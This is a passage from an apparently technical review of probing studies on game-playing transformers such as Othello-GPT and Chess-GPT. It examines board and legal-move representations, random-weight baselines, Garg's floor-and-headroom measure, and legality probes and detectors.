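Because Chess-GPT's tokens are characters, researchers must also choose where in the text to read the board. After the "Nf" of Nf3, the move is only half written, so there is no clear correct board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore read the activations at the full stop after each move number, just before White's move.

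The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the 16-layer model and 99.1% for the 8-layer model, about 24 or 25 percentage points above probes on untrained networks. At least half of a chessboard is always empty, so a probe could have high accuracy and still misclassify many pieces, but the F1 scores for individual pieces were also high. In the 16-layer model, they ranged from 0.983 for the opponent's king to 0.998 for the player's own bishops and queen. The lowest F1 score in the 8-layer model was 0.973, for the opponent's rooks.

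Many chess pieces stay on their starting squares for much of a game, so a probe could guess their positions from the move number. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by leaving out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. The linear probe's F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

The 8-layer model's probes peaked at layer 6, but the 16-layer model's probes did not reach similar accuracy until layer 12. Karvonen had thought it would be best for a network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. Instead, the deeper model took twice as many layers to produce a slightly more accurate board. The layer at which a board becomes readable therefore depends on the network's size as well as the game's difficulty.

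Results for checkers are weaker. *CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) used relative labels on the 32 playable squares, and its best linear probe reached about 87%, compared with about 76% for random weights. The model behind that score was trained on random games and rarely produced valid moves, so a partly readable board does not guarantee legal play.

### How often the whole board is right

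An accuracy of 99.6% is the share of individual squares that a probe classifies correctly. Legality depends on many squares at once. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of getting a whole board right would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

So about 23% of boards would contain at least one mistake. That share would rise to about 44% at 99.1% accuracy, the figure for the 8-layer chess model, and to 67% at 98.3%, the best accuracy of the nonlinear Othello probes.

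Errors are probably not independent. If an Othello probe misses the effect of one move, it may get a whole run of discs wrong. A chess probe that puts a knight on the wrong square makes two errors, one on that square and one on the knight's actual square. For a given error rate, fewer boards contain an error when errors cluster. At 99.6% accuracy per square, the average board has 64 × 0.004 = 0.256 errors, so at most 25.6% of boards can contain an error and at least 74.4% must be perfect. The 77% figure is therefore near the bottom of the possible range.

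The average accuracy also hides differences between stages of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that their Othello probes become less accurate towards the end.

When a probe misreads one square, the legal moves computed from its board may change a great deal or not at all. After Black opens with C5, White's legal moves are C4, C6 and E6. If the probe reads the black disc on C5 as an empty square, the rules still give the same three moves, because none of them uses C5. If it instead reads the black disc on D5 as white, the rules give B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. B5, D3 and F5 are illegal, and the legal move C6 is missing. In chess, the bishop on f1 in the earlier example has five legal moves, all on one diagonal. If a probe wrongly put a white pawn on e2, the bishop would appear to have none.

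Othello-GPT makes fewer illegal moves than these figures would suggest. Suppose it applied the rules to the board that a probe reads, 23% of those boards were wrong, and each wrong board added one illegal move to ten legal ones. If it chose among the resulting moves with equal probability, about 2% of its choices would be illegal. The actual rate in games sampled from the model is about 0.2%. Either most of the probe's mistakes are on squares that don't affect the next move, or the network has information about legality that the probe does not recover. Nanda and colleagues raise the possibility that, late in the game, the network doesn't compute the full board because it can find legal moves in another way.

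### Castling and en passant

Whether a player may castle or capture en passant depends on earlier moves, so it can't be determined from the contents of the 64 squares alone. Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes for both on activations after the sixth layer of the 8-layer Chess-GPT. The probe for whether the player to move still had the right to castle reached an F1 of 1.00, as did separate probes for castling on each side of the board. The probe for whether a legal en passant capture was available reached 0.96.

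The castling result is weaker evidence of a learned representation than it looks, because the same probe scored 0.89 on a network with random weights. Castling has its own notation in the game record, and players usually lose the right to castle as the game goes on, so a probe can infer much of the answer from the recorded characters and the move number.

The en passant probe scored 0.00 on the random network. The notation for the last move doesn't show whether en passant is possible, because "d5" can describe a pawn that advanced two squares from d7 or one square from d6. The network has to combine the last move with where the pawn stood before it. The probe gives a single yes or no for the whole board, so it doesn't identify the capture. A program that used it to list the legal moves would still need to find out which pawn had just moved.

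## What a probe's score depends on

Linear probes classify 99.6% of squares correctly in both Othello-GPT and the larger Chess-GPT, but some of that accuracy would be possible even if the networks didn't track the board. The list of moves already shows part of the answer, such as which Othello squares are still empty, and a flexible probe can compute more of it by itself. Researchers use controls to estimate both contributions. A probe's score also depends on the network's size, the games it trained on, the rules of the game and how the moves are written.

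### Probes on untrained networks

The most common control is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about the game. The table compares probe scores for untrained and trained networks, each at its best layer, as a percentage of squares. The first two rows come from Li and colleagues, the third from Nanda and colleagues, and the last two from Karvonen.

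| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, linear, absolute encoding | 73.3 | 79.6 |
| Othello, nonlinear, absolute encoding | 74.6 | 98.3 |
| Othello, linear, relative encoding | 37 | 99.6 |
| Chess, linear, 8 layers | 75.0 | 99.1 |
| Chess, linear, 16 layers | 74.7 | 99.6 |

Li and colleagues were not surprised that probes of their untrained network beat a constant guess, since even random weights preserve some information about the moves. In a random network, attention blends the embeddings of the earlier moves in roughly equal amounts. Sixty random vectors of 512 numbers are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a linear probe can tell which of them went into the blend, and therefore which squares are occupied. It is harder to recover who played each move, because the network marks order by adding a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and after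 the blending little connects a move to its place.

If this is right, a probe on an untrained network should find the empty squares and guess the colour of the discs. Each move fills one square, so in positions after 1 to 59 moves an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty, or 47%. The expected accuracy is then

47 + 53/2 = 73.5%

The linear probes of Li and colleagues scored between 71.1% and 73.3% on the untrained network, depending on the layer. (A footnote in their paper implies that 53% of squares are empty, which would make the expected accuracy 76.5%. Their main text gives about 53% as the error rate for always answering "empty", which fits the arithmetic of the game.)

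The untrained chess networks have similar scores for a different reason. At least half of a chessboard is empty, and many pieces stay where they started. For individual piece types, Karvonen's probes had F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.68 on untrained networks, compared with at least 0.97 on trained ones. Kings were among the easiest pieces to identify, and bishops and knights were the hardest, perhaps because players tend to move them early.

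A probe can score well just because its test cases fall in a narrow range, as Karvonen's probes for player skill show. His first probe estimated White's rating with an average error of 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so any guess near the middle was fairly close. When he instead trained probes to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050, the gap became clearer, with about 90% accuracy for the trained networks and 70% for the untrained ones.

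### Why the two Othello baselines disagree

Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network scores 33.9% to 37%, about half the figure in Li and colleagues. They do not comment on how low this is, though always answering "empty" would score about 47%. Another of their baselines, which uses no activations and picks the most common label for each square at each move, scores 61.8%.

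The relative encoding can't explain the gap. "Empty" means the same thing in both encodings, so a probe that found the empty squares and guessed the rest would score over 70% in both. Giving the three labels equal weight in the average wouldn't explain it either, because the same probe would then score (100 + 50 + 50)/3, or 67%.

A probe would score about one in three if its answers had nothing to do with the board. The most likely explanation is that the control probe failed to train, or that the researchers fitted it to one network and tested it on another. Nanda and colleagues did apply the trained network's output matrix to an untrained network for a different baseline, but they describe the control probe as trained on the untrained network. Whatever the cause, roughly 73% is the better estimate of a probe's accuracy on a network with random weights. Their main result still holds, since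 99.6% is also far above 73%.

### What a flexible probe can learn by itself

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites Hewitt and Liang (2019) for the warning that an expressive probe can learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the probe predicts labels randomly assigned to words. The network can't have computed these labels, so a high score on them means the probe has memorised them. A good probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

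In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang worried that the nonlinear Othello probes, which have two layers, might also be expressive enough to compute a board that the network doesn't represent. They also argued that a network whose predictions are a linear function of its last activation should represent the board linearly if it uses one. The second argument is weaker, because the layers between the probed activation and the last one contain nonlinear parts that could use a board represented nonlinearly.

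Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy on the untrained network by only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, compared with as much as 20.5 points on the trained network. A nonlinear probe therefore can't work out the colours from every set of activations that preserves the moves. But the comparison is imperfect, because an untrained network's activations don't clearly distinguish who played which move. A trained network might represent that information in a form the probe can easily use, and the probe might then estimate some of the flips itself.

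### Garg's floor and headroom

An untrained network shows what happens to survive random weights, which may be less than a simple summary of the moves would give. Garg instead proposes choosing the summary explicitly and measuring how well it predicts the probe's target. This is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between them. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

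U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the summary, and 1 means it recovers everything the input determines. For numerical targets, Garg defines the floor as the largest share of the target's variance that the summary can explain. Othello squares have three possible labels, so their floor is an accuracy. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

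Garg used three summaries, each of which adds to the one before, and none of which simulates flips:

| Summary | What it adds | Floor, absolute | Floor, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| O₁ | The move number and the square's position | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| O₂ | Whether the square was among the last four moves, which player moved there, and its distance from the latest move | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| O₃ | Whether anyone has ever played there, which player, and how many moves ago | 0.80 | 0.81 |

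The floor for O₁ agrees with the 61.8% baseline of Nanda and colleagues, which uses the same information. O₃ is equivalent to the board if no disc ever flipped. After Black opens with C5, for example, that board still has a white disc on D5, so it is wrong on one square, and later in the game it is wrong on many more. The classifiers that Garg trained on these summaries can partly correct for such errors, for instance by learning on which squares discs tend to flip.

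For the probes, Garg ran the original Othello-GPT on 1,000 new random games and took eight positions from each. Whole games went into either the training, validation or test set. The network's top choice was legal in 99.94% of positions across these games, and in 98.67% of positions after a forfeited turn, which the move list doesn't mark. The linear probe for relative encoding reached 0.986, so

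U = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93

Garg reports 92%, from unrounded figures. The probe recovers most of what the flips contribute to the board.

In Garg's positions, about 46% of squares are empty. O₃ identifies all of those, and its classifier gets the owner right for 65% of the discs, which gives a score of 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.65 = 0.81. A probe can beat that score only by getting the owner right for more discs. If the linear probe also identifies every empty square, it must get the owner right for about 97% of the discs to reach 0.986.

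### What the floor does to the original claims

The linear probe for absolute encoding reached 0.745, below the floor of 0.80. The formula gives about −0.3, so disc placement alone can account for the probe's accuracy. Part of the shortfall arises because the best classifier for the floor was a set of decision trees, which is more flexible than a linear probe, but a linear classifier on the same summary still reached 0.76. If the probe finds every empty square, it gets the colour right for only 53% of discs, which is close to chance, as expected if the network stores ownership and the player to move along separate directions.

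This does no harm to the case that Li and colleagues made for a board, which rested on nonlinear probes. For those, the numbers need more care. Garg's nonlinear probe reached 0.892 with absolute encoding, which is 45% of the headroom above O₃. However, Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes the result as a lower bound. The original probe reached 98.3%, and putting that into the formula gives

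(0.983 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.92

The two scores come from different games and different ways of splitting the data, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the low score of 45% probably reflects the size of the probe's training set more than any error in the original claim.

Nanda and colleagues' claim is the best supported, because their probe is linear and recovers nearly all the headroom. The remaining doubt is about the choice of summary, since O₃ describes each square almost in isolation and leaves out who played on the neighbouring squares and when. A disc with several later enemy moves around it has probably flipped, and a summary that included such patterns would have a higher floor. Garg acknowledges that approximate flips would lower the recovered share. With a floor of 0.95, for example, the same probe would recover 72% of the headroom instead of 92%.

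The floor also changes during a game. After 10 moves, 50 squares are empty and 14 have discs, so finding the empty squares and guessing the rest gives 89% accuracy. After 50 moves, the same method gives 58%. A probe that always found the empty squares and identified the owner of 95% of discs would fall from 98.9% accuracy after 10 moves to 95.8% after 50, although its accuracy on discs stayed the same. This effect may partly explain the late-game decline that Nanda and colleagues observed. Garg found a related effect in transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. On unfamiliar data, which were less informative, the share of variance that a probe explained dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of the headroom it recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network still extracted about as much of the available information as before.

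### Random games and human games

Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was 90.6% accurate on the championship version of Othello-GPT and 98.3% accurate on the synthetic version. With the untrained network's 74.6% as a rough floor, the probes close about 63% of the gap to perfect accuracy in the championship network and 93% in the synthetic one. The linear probes differ less, at 76.4% and 79.6%, as expected if neither can detect disc colour.

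The championship network trained on skilled play and on far fewer games. Skilled play might make an internal representation of the board less necessary, because a network can predict many moves from common openings and habits. Or the network may have trained on too few games to learn which discs each move flips.

Karvonen's probes accurately recovered the board from Chess-GPT, which was trained on 16 million human games, so training on human play doesn't prevent a network from learning a board representation that probes can read. This makes it more plausible that the small dataset caused the weaker probe results in Othello, but doesn't establish it, because the game and the notation also differed between the two studies.

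Chess notation also reveals more of the board. The move Nf3 gives both the piece and the square where it lands, so the latest move to a square usually shows what stands there, unless that piece has since left. Chess pieces also don't change sides, as Othello discs do. A baseline that predicted the board from these facts would probably score well above the 75% for untrained networks, so there may be much less room for improvement in chess than Karvonen's baseline suggests. A more direct test of the championship result would be to train an Othello network on about 112,000 random games and see whether probes recover the board from it just as poorly.

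### Smaller networks

Even a small Othello network can develop a representation of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* compares networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer, all trained on more than 20 million random games. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and the largest did so 99.9% of the time.

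The full-sized network in that study was trained separately from Othello-GPT, yet its relative-encoding scores are within 0.1 percentage points of those of Nanda and colleagues at every layer. Its scores rise from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth. The random starting weights evidently make little difference. The match also supports the view that Nanda and colleagues' first relative-encoding score, 90.9%, is for the output of the first layer, not the embedding.

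First-layer scores were similar in the networks with one, four and eight layers. Compared with Garg's richest summary, a first layer at 90.8% has already recovered about half the headroom:

(0.908 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.52

One layer can't work through a game's flips in order, but it can gather which squares each player has played on. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports attention heads that do this even in a one-layer network. Combining that information across neighbouring squares is probably enough to guess many of the flips. Garg's summaries leave out this kind of approximation.

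The first layer's score can therefore serve as a stricter floor for the deeper layers. With a floor of 0.908, a probe that scores 0.995 still closes about 95% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. So the deeper layers do something that a one-step approximation doesn't, and the linear-board claim holds under a much harder comparison than O₃.

Results from the small networks also weaken the evidence linking a readable board to legal play. At 90.8% accuracy, a probe misreads about six squares per board, but even the weakest one-layer network usually predicts a legal move. Either the network has information the probe misses, or it finds most legal moves without an accurate board. When the researchers edited the readable board in one-layer networks, the predictions did not change to match the edits as they did in deeper networks. A network with four layers and one head per layer behaved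 much like the full-sized one, so the threshold seems to lie between one and four layers.

### Changing the rules

A probe's ability to read the board from a network trained on ordinary Othello might depend on some peculiarity of that game's rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) kept the same network design and changed the rules. In their variant NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked run. In DelFlank, a move is legal on a square next to one of the player's own discs, and flanked discs are removed from the board. They trained some networks on one rule set and others on an equal mixture of two, with 20 million games played under each rule set.

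Linear probes with relative encoding recovered the board in every game. The DelFlank result is the most informative because flanking still changes the board in that game but no longer decides which moves are legal. Chawla and colleagues cite a replication of the original Othello findings across other architectures and training methods, but they trained each of their own networks once, at one size and with one random seed.

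In the mixed networks, the two games largely share one representation. The probe directions for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Othello and DelFlank. Chawla and colleagues used the probe directions from one game to edit the network's representation of the board in the other. These edits changed the predicted moves nearly as well as edits using the probe trained on that game. A probe can therefore work on a game it wasn't trained on, even when the two games' probe directions are only moderately similar.

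The shared board causes a difficulty because many move sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but leave some discs with different owners. The network's directions for the two games differ most on squares where these conflicts are common. By the last layer, the frequency of conflict explains 95% of the variation in how much the directions differ. The directions for "empty" are almost identical, as expected, since neither game ever empties a square.

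The network also has to distinguish between the games. Chawla and colleagues trained probes to estimate which game a sequence came from and compared them with a baseline classifier that used only the raw moves. Probes on the first four layers did no better than the baseline, while probes on later layers were about 90% accurate. The researchers traced the signal to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers and edited them on sequences that could have come from either game. Before the edit, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Pushing the components in one direction raised this share to 68%, and pushing them in the other lowered it to 1%. The moves a network treats as legal can therefore depend on its representation of which rules apply, as well as on the board.

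Mixing ordinary Othello with DelFlank had a different result. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after five moves, and about 19 after ten. On sequences legal in both games, the fifth-layer probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate, while the probe for the DelFlank board was only about 67% accurate, although it is reliable on typical DelFlank games. The moves fully determine both boards, so the ceiling is 1 for each, but tracking the DelFlank board barely helps the network predict moves when the sequence nearly always comes from ordinary Othello. An edit at the second layer that pushed the network towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy from 67.1% to 77.4%.

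### Renaming the moves

Chawla and colleagues also made a version of Othello called Iago, which has the same rules but shuffles the tokens for the squares. In a network trained on both versions, the probe directions for ordinary Othello and Iago had a similarity of 0.03, no more than unrelated vectors would have. A probe trained on one version would therefore fail on the other.

The researchers then looked for the rotation that best lined up the two sets of directions, and the similarity rose to 0.98. Some of that rise is automatic, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can bring even random sets of probe directions to a similarity of about 0.68. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation to pairs of activations from matching games, pooled across all layers, and tried it on new games. They gave the network moves in the ordinary notation, rotated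 its activations at a single layer, and checked its predictions against the legal moves in Iago's notation.

A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than spreading the probability evenly over all the moves. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9 because the network assigned high probability to moves in the wrong notation. Applying the rotation at any of the first seven layers brought the score close to 1. At the eighth layer, it worked only early in the game, probably because the network had finished most of its computation in the old notation by that layer.

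So the network learned the same board twice, in two orientations. Because this was one network trained on both notations, the result doesn't show that two separately trained networks would differ only by a rotation.

Notation can also affect how early in a network a probe can recover the board. A linear probe correctly classifies about 91% of squares after Othello-GPT's first layer, but Karvonen and colleagues report that linear probes recover very little of the board after Chess-GPT's first layer. Chess-GPT has to combine characters into moves before it can place any pieces, which may account for much of the delay.

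### When squares are the wrong unit

All these probes rely on a network storing its board one square at a time. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found a different arrangement in an 8-layer transformer trained to solve Sudoku, where each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3×3 box. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles, but linear probes for the digit in each cell peaked at about 80% accuracy, which might suggest that it represented the grid only roughly.

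Probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box made no errors in the middle layers. Nor did probes for the digits still allowed in each cell, which are the closest Sudoku equivalent of a legal set. The two results are connected. Let r, c and b be 1 if a digit is already in the cell's row, column and box, and 0 if it isn't. An empty cell can take the digit exactly when

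r + c + b = 0

A linear probe can check this with a weighted sum and a threshold. It can't recover the digit in a cell from the same three numbers, because a digit can appear in the row, column and box without being in the cell where they meet.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence of computation than they look. Each token names a digit and a cell, so finding out whether row 3 contains a 5 only requires checking whether any of nine tokens has appeared. A probe trained on a simple summary of the input would already score near 1, leaving almost no room for a probe on the network to do better. The contents of each cell are even easier to find, since a single token gives the answer, yet the network represents them less clearly. Its vectors have 576 numbers, fewer than the 729 possible tokens but more than the 243 combinations of a digit with a row, column or box. The network appears to lose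 some information about the cells, which a person would look for first, while preserving the facts that determine which digits are allowed.

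## Probes trained on legality itself

A probe can predict legality directly rather than the contents of each square. A backward-looking probe uses the activation at a move to predict whether that move was legal, while a forward-looking probe uses the same activation to predict which moves are legal next. In Othello, after Black opens with C5, a forward-looking probe should predict C4, C6 and E6. If White then plays D6, a backward-looking probe should classify that move as illegal.

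Only the forward-looking target is the set of legal moves. The backward-looking target is whether a single move was legal. In a legal game the answer is always yes, so researchers have to create illegal moves to train the probe. Most published legality probes are still backward-looking, and Cao and colleagues describe them in the most detail.

### Swapping one move for an illegal one

Cao and colleagues started from 800 games of random legal play. At each move, they kept everything up to that point and replaced the move with an illegal one, chosen at random from all the squares that break a given rule. They did this separately for each of the three rules. With White to reply to C5, for example, the inputs could be:

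| Moves | Class of the last move |
|---|---|
| C5 C4 | legal |
| C5 C5 | occupied square |
| C5 D6 | no flanking |
| C5 E3 | legal only for the opponent |

The labels have a separate class for moves that are legal only for the opponent, although these moves also fail to flank for the player whose turn it is. The "no flanking" class therefore covers only empty squares where neither player could move. Some of these squares, such as those with no discs around them, are much easier to recognise than others.

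The inputs for a given position differ only in the last token, so a probe can't score well by distinguishing between games or stages of play. The probes read the residual stream at that token, after the sixth of Othello-GPT's eight layers. Cao and colleagues chose this layer because their board probe was about equally accurate there and in the two layers after it (99.4% to 99.5%). Legality might be easier to decode at another layer.

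*Probing Othello and Chess Transformers for Representations of Legal Moves* trained one linear probe to separate legal from illegal moves and another to choose among the four classes. Both probes used 480 games for training, another 160 for tuning and another 160 for testing. The paper points out that drawing the games again with a different random seed would not be a replication, because they all come from the same small part of a larger collection.

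### How accurate the probes are

The two-way probe had about 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. The four-way probe had 77.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Its F1 score was lowest for occupied squares, at 0.64, and averaged about 0.82 across the other three classes.

It is odd that occupied squares should be the hardest. The four centre squares have no tokens, so a move to an occupied square always repeats an earlier token, and a one-line program could catch every case from the move list. Garg computed floors for the contents of squares, not for legality, but the same reasoning applies here. If about a third of the illegal moves in the two-way test were on occupied squares, a classifier that only looked for repeats would be right on all of those and on every legal move, for an accuracy of

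1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 67%

The probe then achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over this floor. The floor would be higher if the summary also included the move number and the square, since some moves, such as a move to a corner early in the game, are nearly always illegal.

The probe may do poorly on moves to occupied squares because it detects flipped discs. Every legal move flips at least one disc, and these legality probes operate at about the depth where Nanda and colleagues could read flips best. A move that flanks nothing should produce no flips. But an occupied square can still be next to a run of opposing discs that ends in one of the player's own, and the network may process a move there as an ordinary flanking move. A probe that relied on flips would then miss many of these violations. One test would be to compare the probe's accuracy on occupied squares that would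 flank discs if they were empty with its accuracy on those that wouldn't.

A backward-looking probe could recover the legal set by testing all 60 moves in turn, but this one would do so inaccurately. If ten moves were legal and the probe erred on 11% of both legal and illegal moves, it would miss about one legal move and accept five or six illegal ones. The network's next-move predictions are far more accurate.

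### The directions the probes use

Cao and colleagues also compared the probes' directions in activation space and found that the four-way probe's "legal" direction is roughly opposite to the two-way probe's "illegal" direction (cosine similarity −0.83). This is a useful check that both probes distinguish legal from illegal moves in a similar way, although they were trained on the same games.

The directions for the three violations all have negative similarities with one another. The paper explains this by noting that a move can belong to only one class, but the way it calculates the directions would produce negative values anyway. For each of the four classes, the researchers took the probe's weights and subtracted the average over all four, so the four resulting vectors add up to zero. If they have equal length and an average similarity of c, then

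0 = 4 + 12c

which gives c = −1/3. The similarities must therefore be negative on average, whatever the network represents.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a separate direction for each class on each of the 60 playable squares and plotted these on a two-dimensional map, which tries to place directions close together if the angle between them is small. The classes form separate groups, but the researchers warn against reading anything into the finer arrangement. The map scored 0.504 on a measure of how well it preserves the order of the angles, worse than the 0.574 they obtained from data with no structure. It also describes the data used to fit the directions, so it is not a test on new games.

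### Detecting violations without labels

Cao and colleagues then looked for a way to detect illegal moves without training on examples of them. Let z(t) be the activation at move t. The step length is the distance the activations travel from one move to the next:

d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖

Step lengths vary over a game, so the researchers compared each one with the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same move number in legal games:

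g(t) = −(d(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

Because of the minus sign, a step shorter than usual gets a high score. The detector takes the average of g over move t and the three moves after it, subtracts the average over the four moves before it, and multiplies the result by a constant. It needs a collection of games known to be legal, but no illegal examples.

The test set was 500 games with one move changed in each and the later moves left as they were. The detector's AUROC was about 0.68 for illegal moves overall, 0.76 for flanking violations and 0.60 for occupied squares. Step length did better than the length of the activation vector and the angle between consecutive steps in nearly every comparison.

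The later moves complicate the test because some may not be legal on the changed board, and three of them count towards the detector's score. The researchers partly control for this by comparing each illegal move with a different legal move inserted at the same point, because a legal substitution also leaves the rest of the game mismatched.

Computing step length from a sparse autoencoder's activations instead of the residual stream improved the results for several of the eight autoencoder types tested. The gated type, which calculates separately whether a direction is active and how strongly, did best, with an AUROC of about 0.75. Some of its advantage may be luck, because it was selected using the same 500 games. The eight autoencoders also differed widely in how well they preserved the board.

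These scores are too low for monitoring a game. At the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, the residual-stream detector catches 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32% of legal ones. When Othello-GPT's moves are sampled, about 20 in 10,000 are illegal. The detector would catch about 13 of those and raise over 3,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 240 would be correct. Even this estimate assumes that the model's own illegal moves are as easy to detect as randomly chosen ones.

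It isn't clear why illegal moves shorten the step. With relative encoding, flipped discs keep their labels, so a move that flips nothing changes more labels than a legal move, which would suggest a longer step. The missing flip signals might outweigh this effect, or the layers might respond more weakly to unfamiliar input.

The effect on the activations is also temporary. In another experiment, the researchers let the model continue each game after the changed move. About eight moves later, games with an illegal move differed no more from the original game than games with a different legal move did.

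### Rule or surprise?

Othello-GPT was trained on no illegal moves, so the probes may be detecting something other than illegality. Because the model learned from random legal play, it assigns illegal moves much lower probability than legal ones, and therefore much higher surprise (−log p, the training loss for a move). A probe could separate the two by detecting surprise, or merely by detecting activations unlike any that occur in legal games.

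(Moves that are legal only for the opponent are a partial exception, because of forfeited turns.)

The four-way result is evidence against the simplest version of this objection, because surprise is a single number and could distinguish four classes only if each had its own range of values. But the violations also differ in other ways, such as whether a token repeats and whether any discs flip, so the probe could tell them apart even if the network hadn't checked whether the move was legal.

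Cao and colleagues include a control in which the probe scores one legal replacement move against another. The AUROC was 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This confirms that the scoring is fair, but a probe that detected surprise rather than legality would also score near 0.5, because both moves are legal and about equally probable.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem, though it concerns the board and not legality. They found 1,000 positions with a legal move that flips exactly one disc and another that leaves that disc alone. The two moves should be about equally surprising. After the first move, the board probe's scores for "mine" and "theirs" on that disc's square shifted by about 14 logits compared with the second. The network therefore updates its representation of the board according to the flanking rule, at least for legal moves.

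Several controls could help to separate rule from surprise, and the paper has none of them:

- **Legal moves with different probabilities.** A legal move has a probability of about 50% when there are two options and 5% when there are twenty. If the probe detects surprise, it should rate the second kind as more likely to be illegal. This needs no new model or games.
- **The model's own probability as a baseline.** Researchers could score each move by the probability the model gave it one step earlier. Othello-GPT ranks legal moves above illegal ones so reliably that this baseline would probably beat the probe's AUROC of 0.94.
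- **The model's own mistakes.** Of the 1,000 games that Cao and colleagues sampled, 115 contain an illegal move, and the model must have given some of those moves a fairly high probability. A probe that still flagged them would be detecting more than surprise. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model may have misjudged the board.
- **An untrained network.** A probe on random weights would show how much of the score comes from repeated tokens and other patterns in the input.

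The most direct control is to train the probe on improbable legal moves and probable illegal ones, so that the more surprising moves are the legal ones. This is hard with Othello-GPT, which rarely gives an illegal move a high probability. It would be easier with a model trained on skilled play, because many legal moves are very rare in such games.

Researchers have run this control on language models, where the equivalent question is whether a probe detects grammar or only probable sentences. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 models with a simple probe that uses the direction from the average activation for ungrammatical sentences to the average for grammatical ones. They fitted it on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth, then tested it on other sets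 of sentences. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.19 percentage points, whereas a probe that relied on probability should have dropped to chance or below. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports only a moderate correlation between its probe's scores and sentence probability.

These results make it plausible that a network can represent whether a sequence follows the rules separately from how probable it is, but they don't settle the question for Othello-GPT. Ordinary text contains many rare grammatical sentences and a fair number of common errors, so a language model may benefit from representing the two properties separately. Random legal games contain no equivalent of these sentences or errors.

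Cao and colleagues describe step length as correlated with illegal moves but make no causal claim. They leave it to future work to test whether changing the activations can push the model towards a particular violation.

### Probes for the next legal moves

Forward-looking probes have been studied much less. The main published result comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who trained a linear probe to predict, for each square of a chessboard, whether the player to move can legally move a piece there. They used the same Chess-GPT activations as for their castling and en passant probes. The probe's F1 score was 0.92, compared with 0.65 on a network with random weights.

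This target is simpler than the legal set because it leaves out which piece moves. In the earlier chess example (e4 e5, Nf3 Nc6, d4 h6), White can move a bishop, the queen or the king to e2, but the label for that square is just "yes". Even a probe that predicted every label correctly would therefore not provide a list of legal moves.

This result is still more informative than legality at Othello-GPT's output, because Chess-GPT's training penalty doesn't directly require it to separate all legal moves from illegal ones. The best evidence would be correct probe predictions for squares that a piece could reach but no sensible player would choose. Karvonen and colleagues don't report separate scores for such squares, so the 0.92 might depend partly on moves that people often make.

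The same study has results for several other properties that bear on what a player can do next:

| Property | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Squares the player can move to | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Two pieces of one type can reach the same square | 0.72 | 0.13 |
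| One of the player's pieces is pinned | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| The player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Karvonen and colleagues take a score below 0.95 as a sign that Chess-GPT doesn't represent a property linearly. By that standard, it doesn't linearly represent the squares a player can move to. They say more experiments are needed to tell whether it represents such properties at all. The low score for pins is notable because pins make otherwise normal moves illegal. But that probe gives one answer for the whole board, and "at least one piece is pinned" is hard to express as a weighted sum even if the network represents each pin clearly. A separate probe for each square would be a fairer test.

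There appears to be no published score for an equivalent Othello probe. Karvonen and colleagues left out this group of properties for Othello because their Othello model was trained on random moves. A forward-looking Othello probe would be easy to train and most useful in the early and middle layers, before the network produces its prediction.

### Sparse-autoencoder features for legal moves

Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for the legal set. They are trained without labels, so finding a direction (usually called a feature) that matches "C4 is legal" is better evidence that the network represents this fact as a unit than finding one with a probe.

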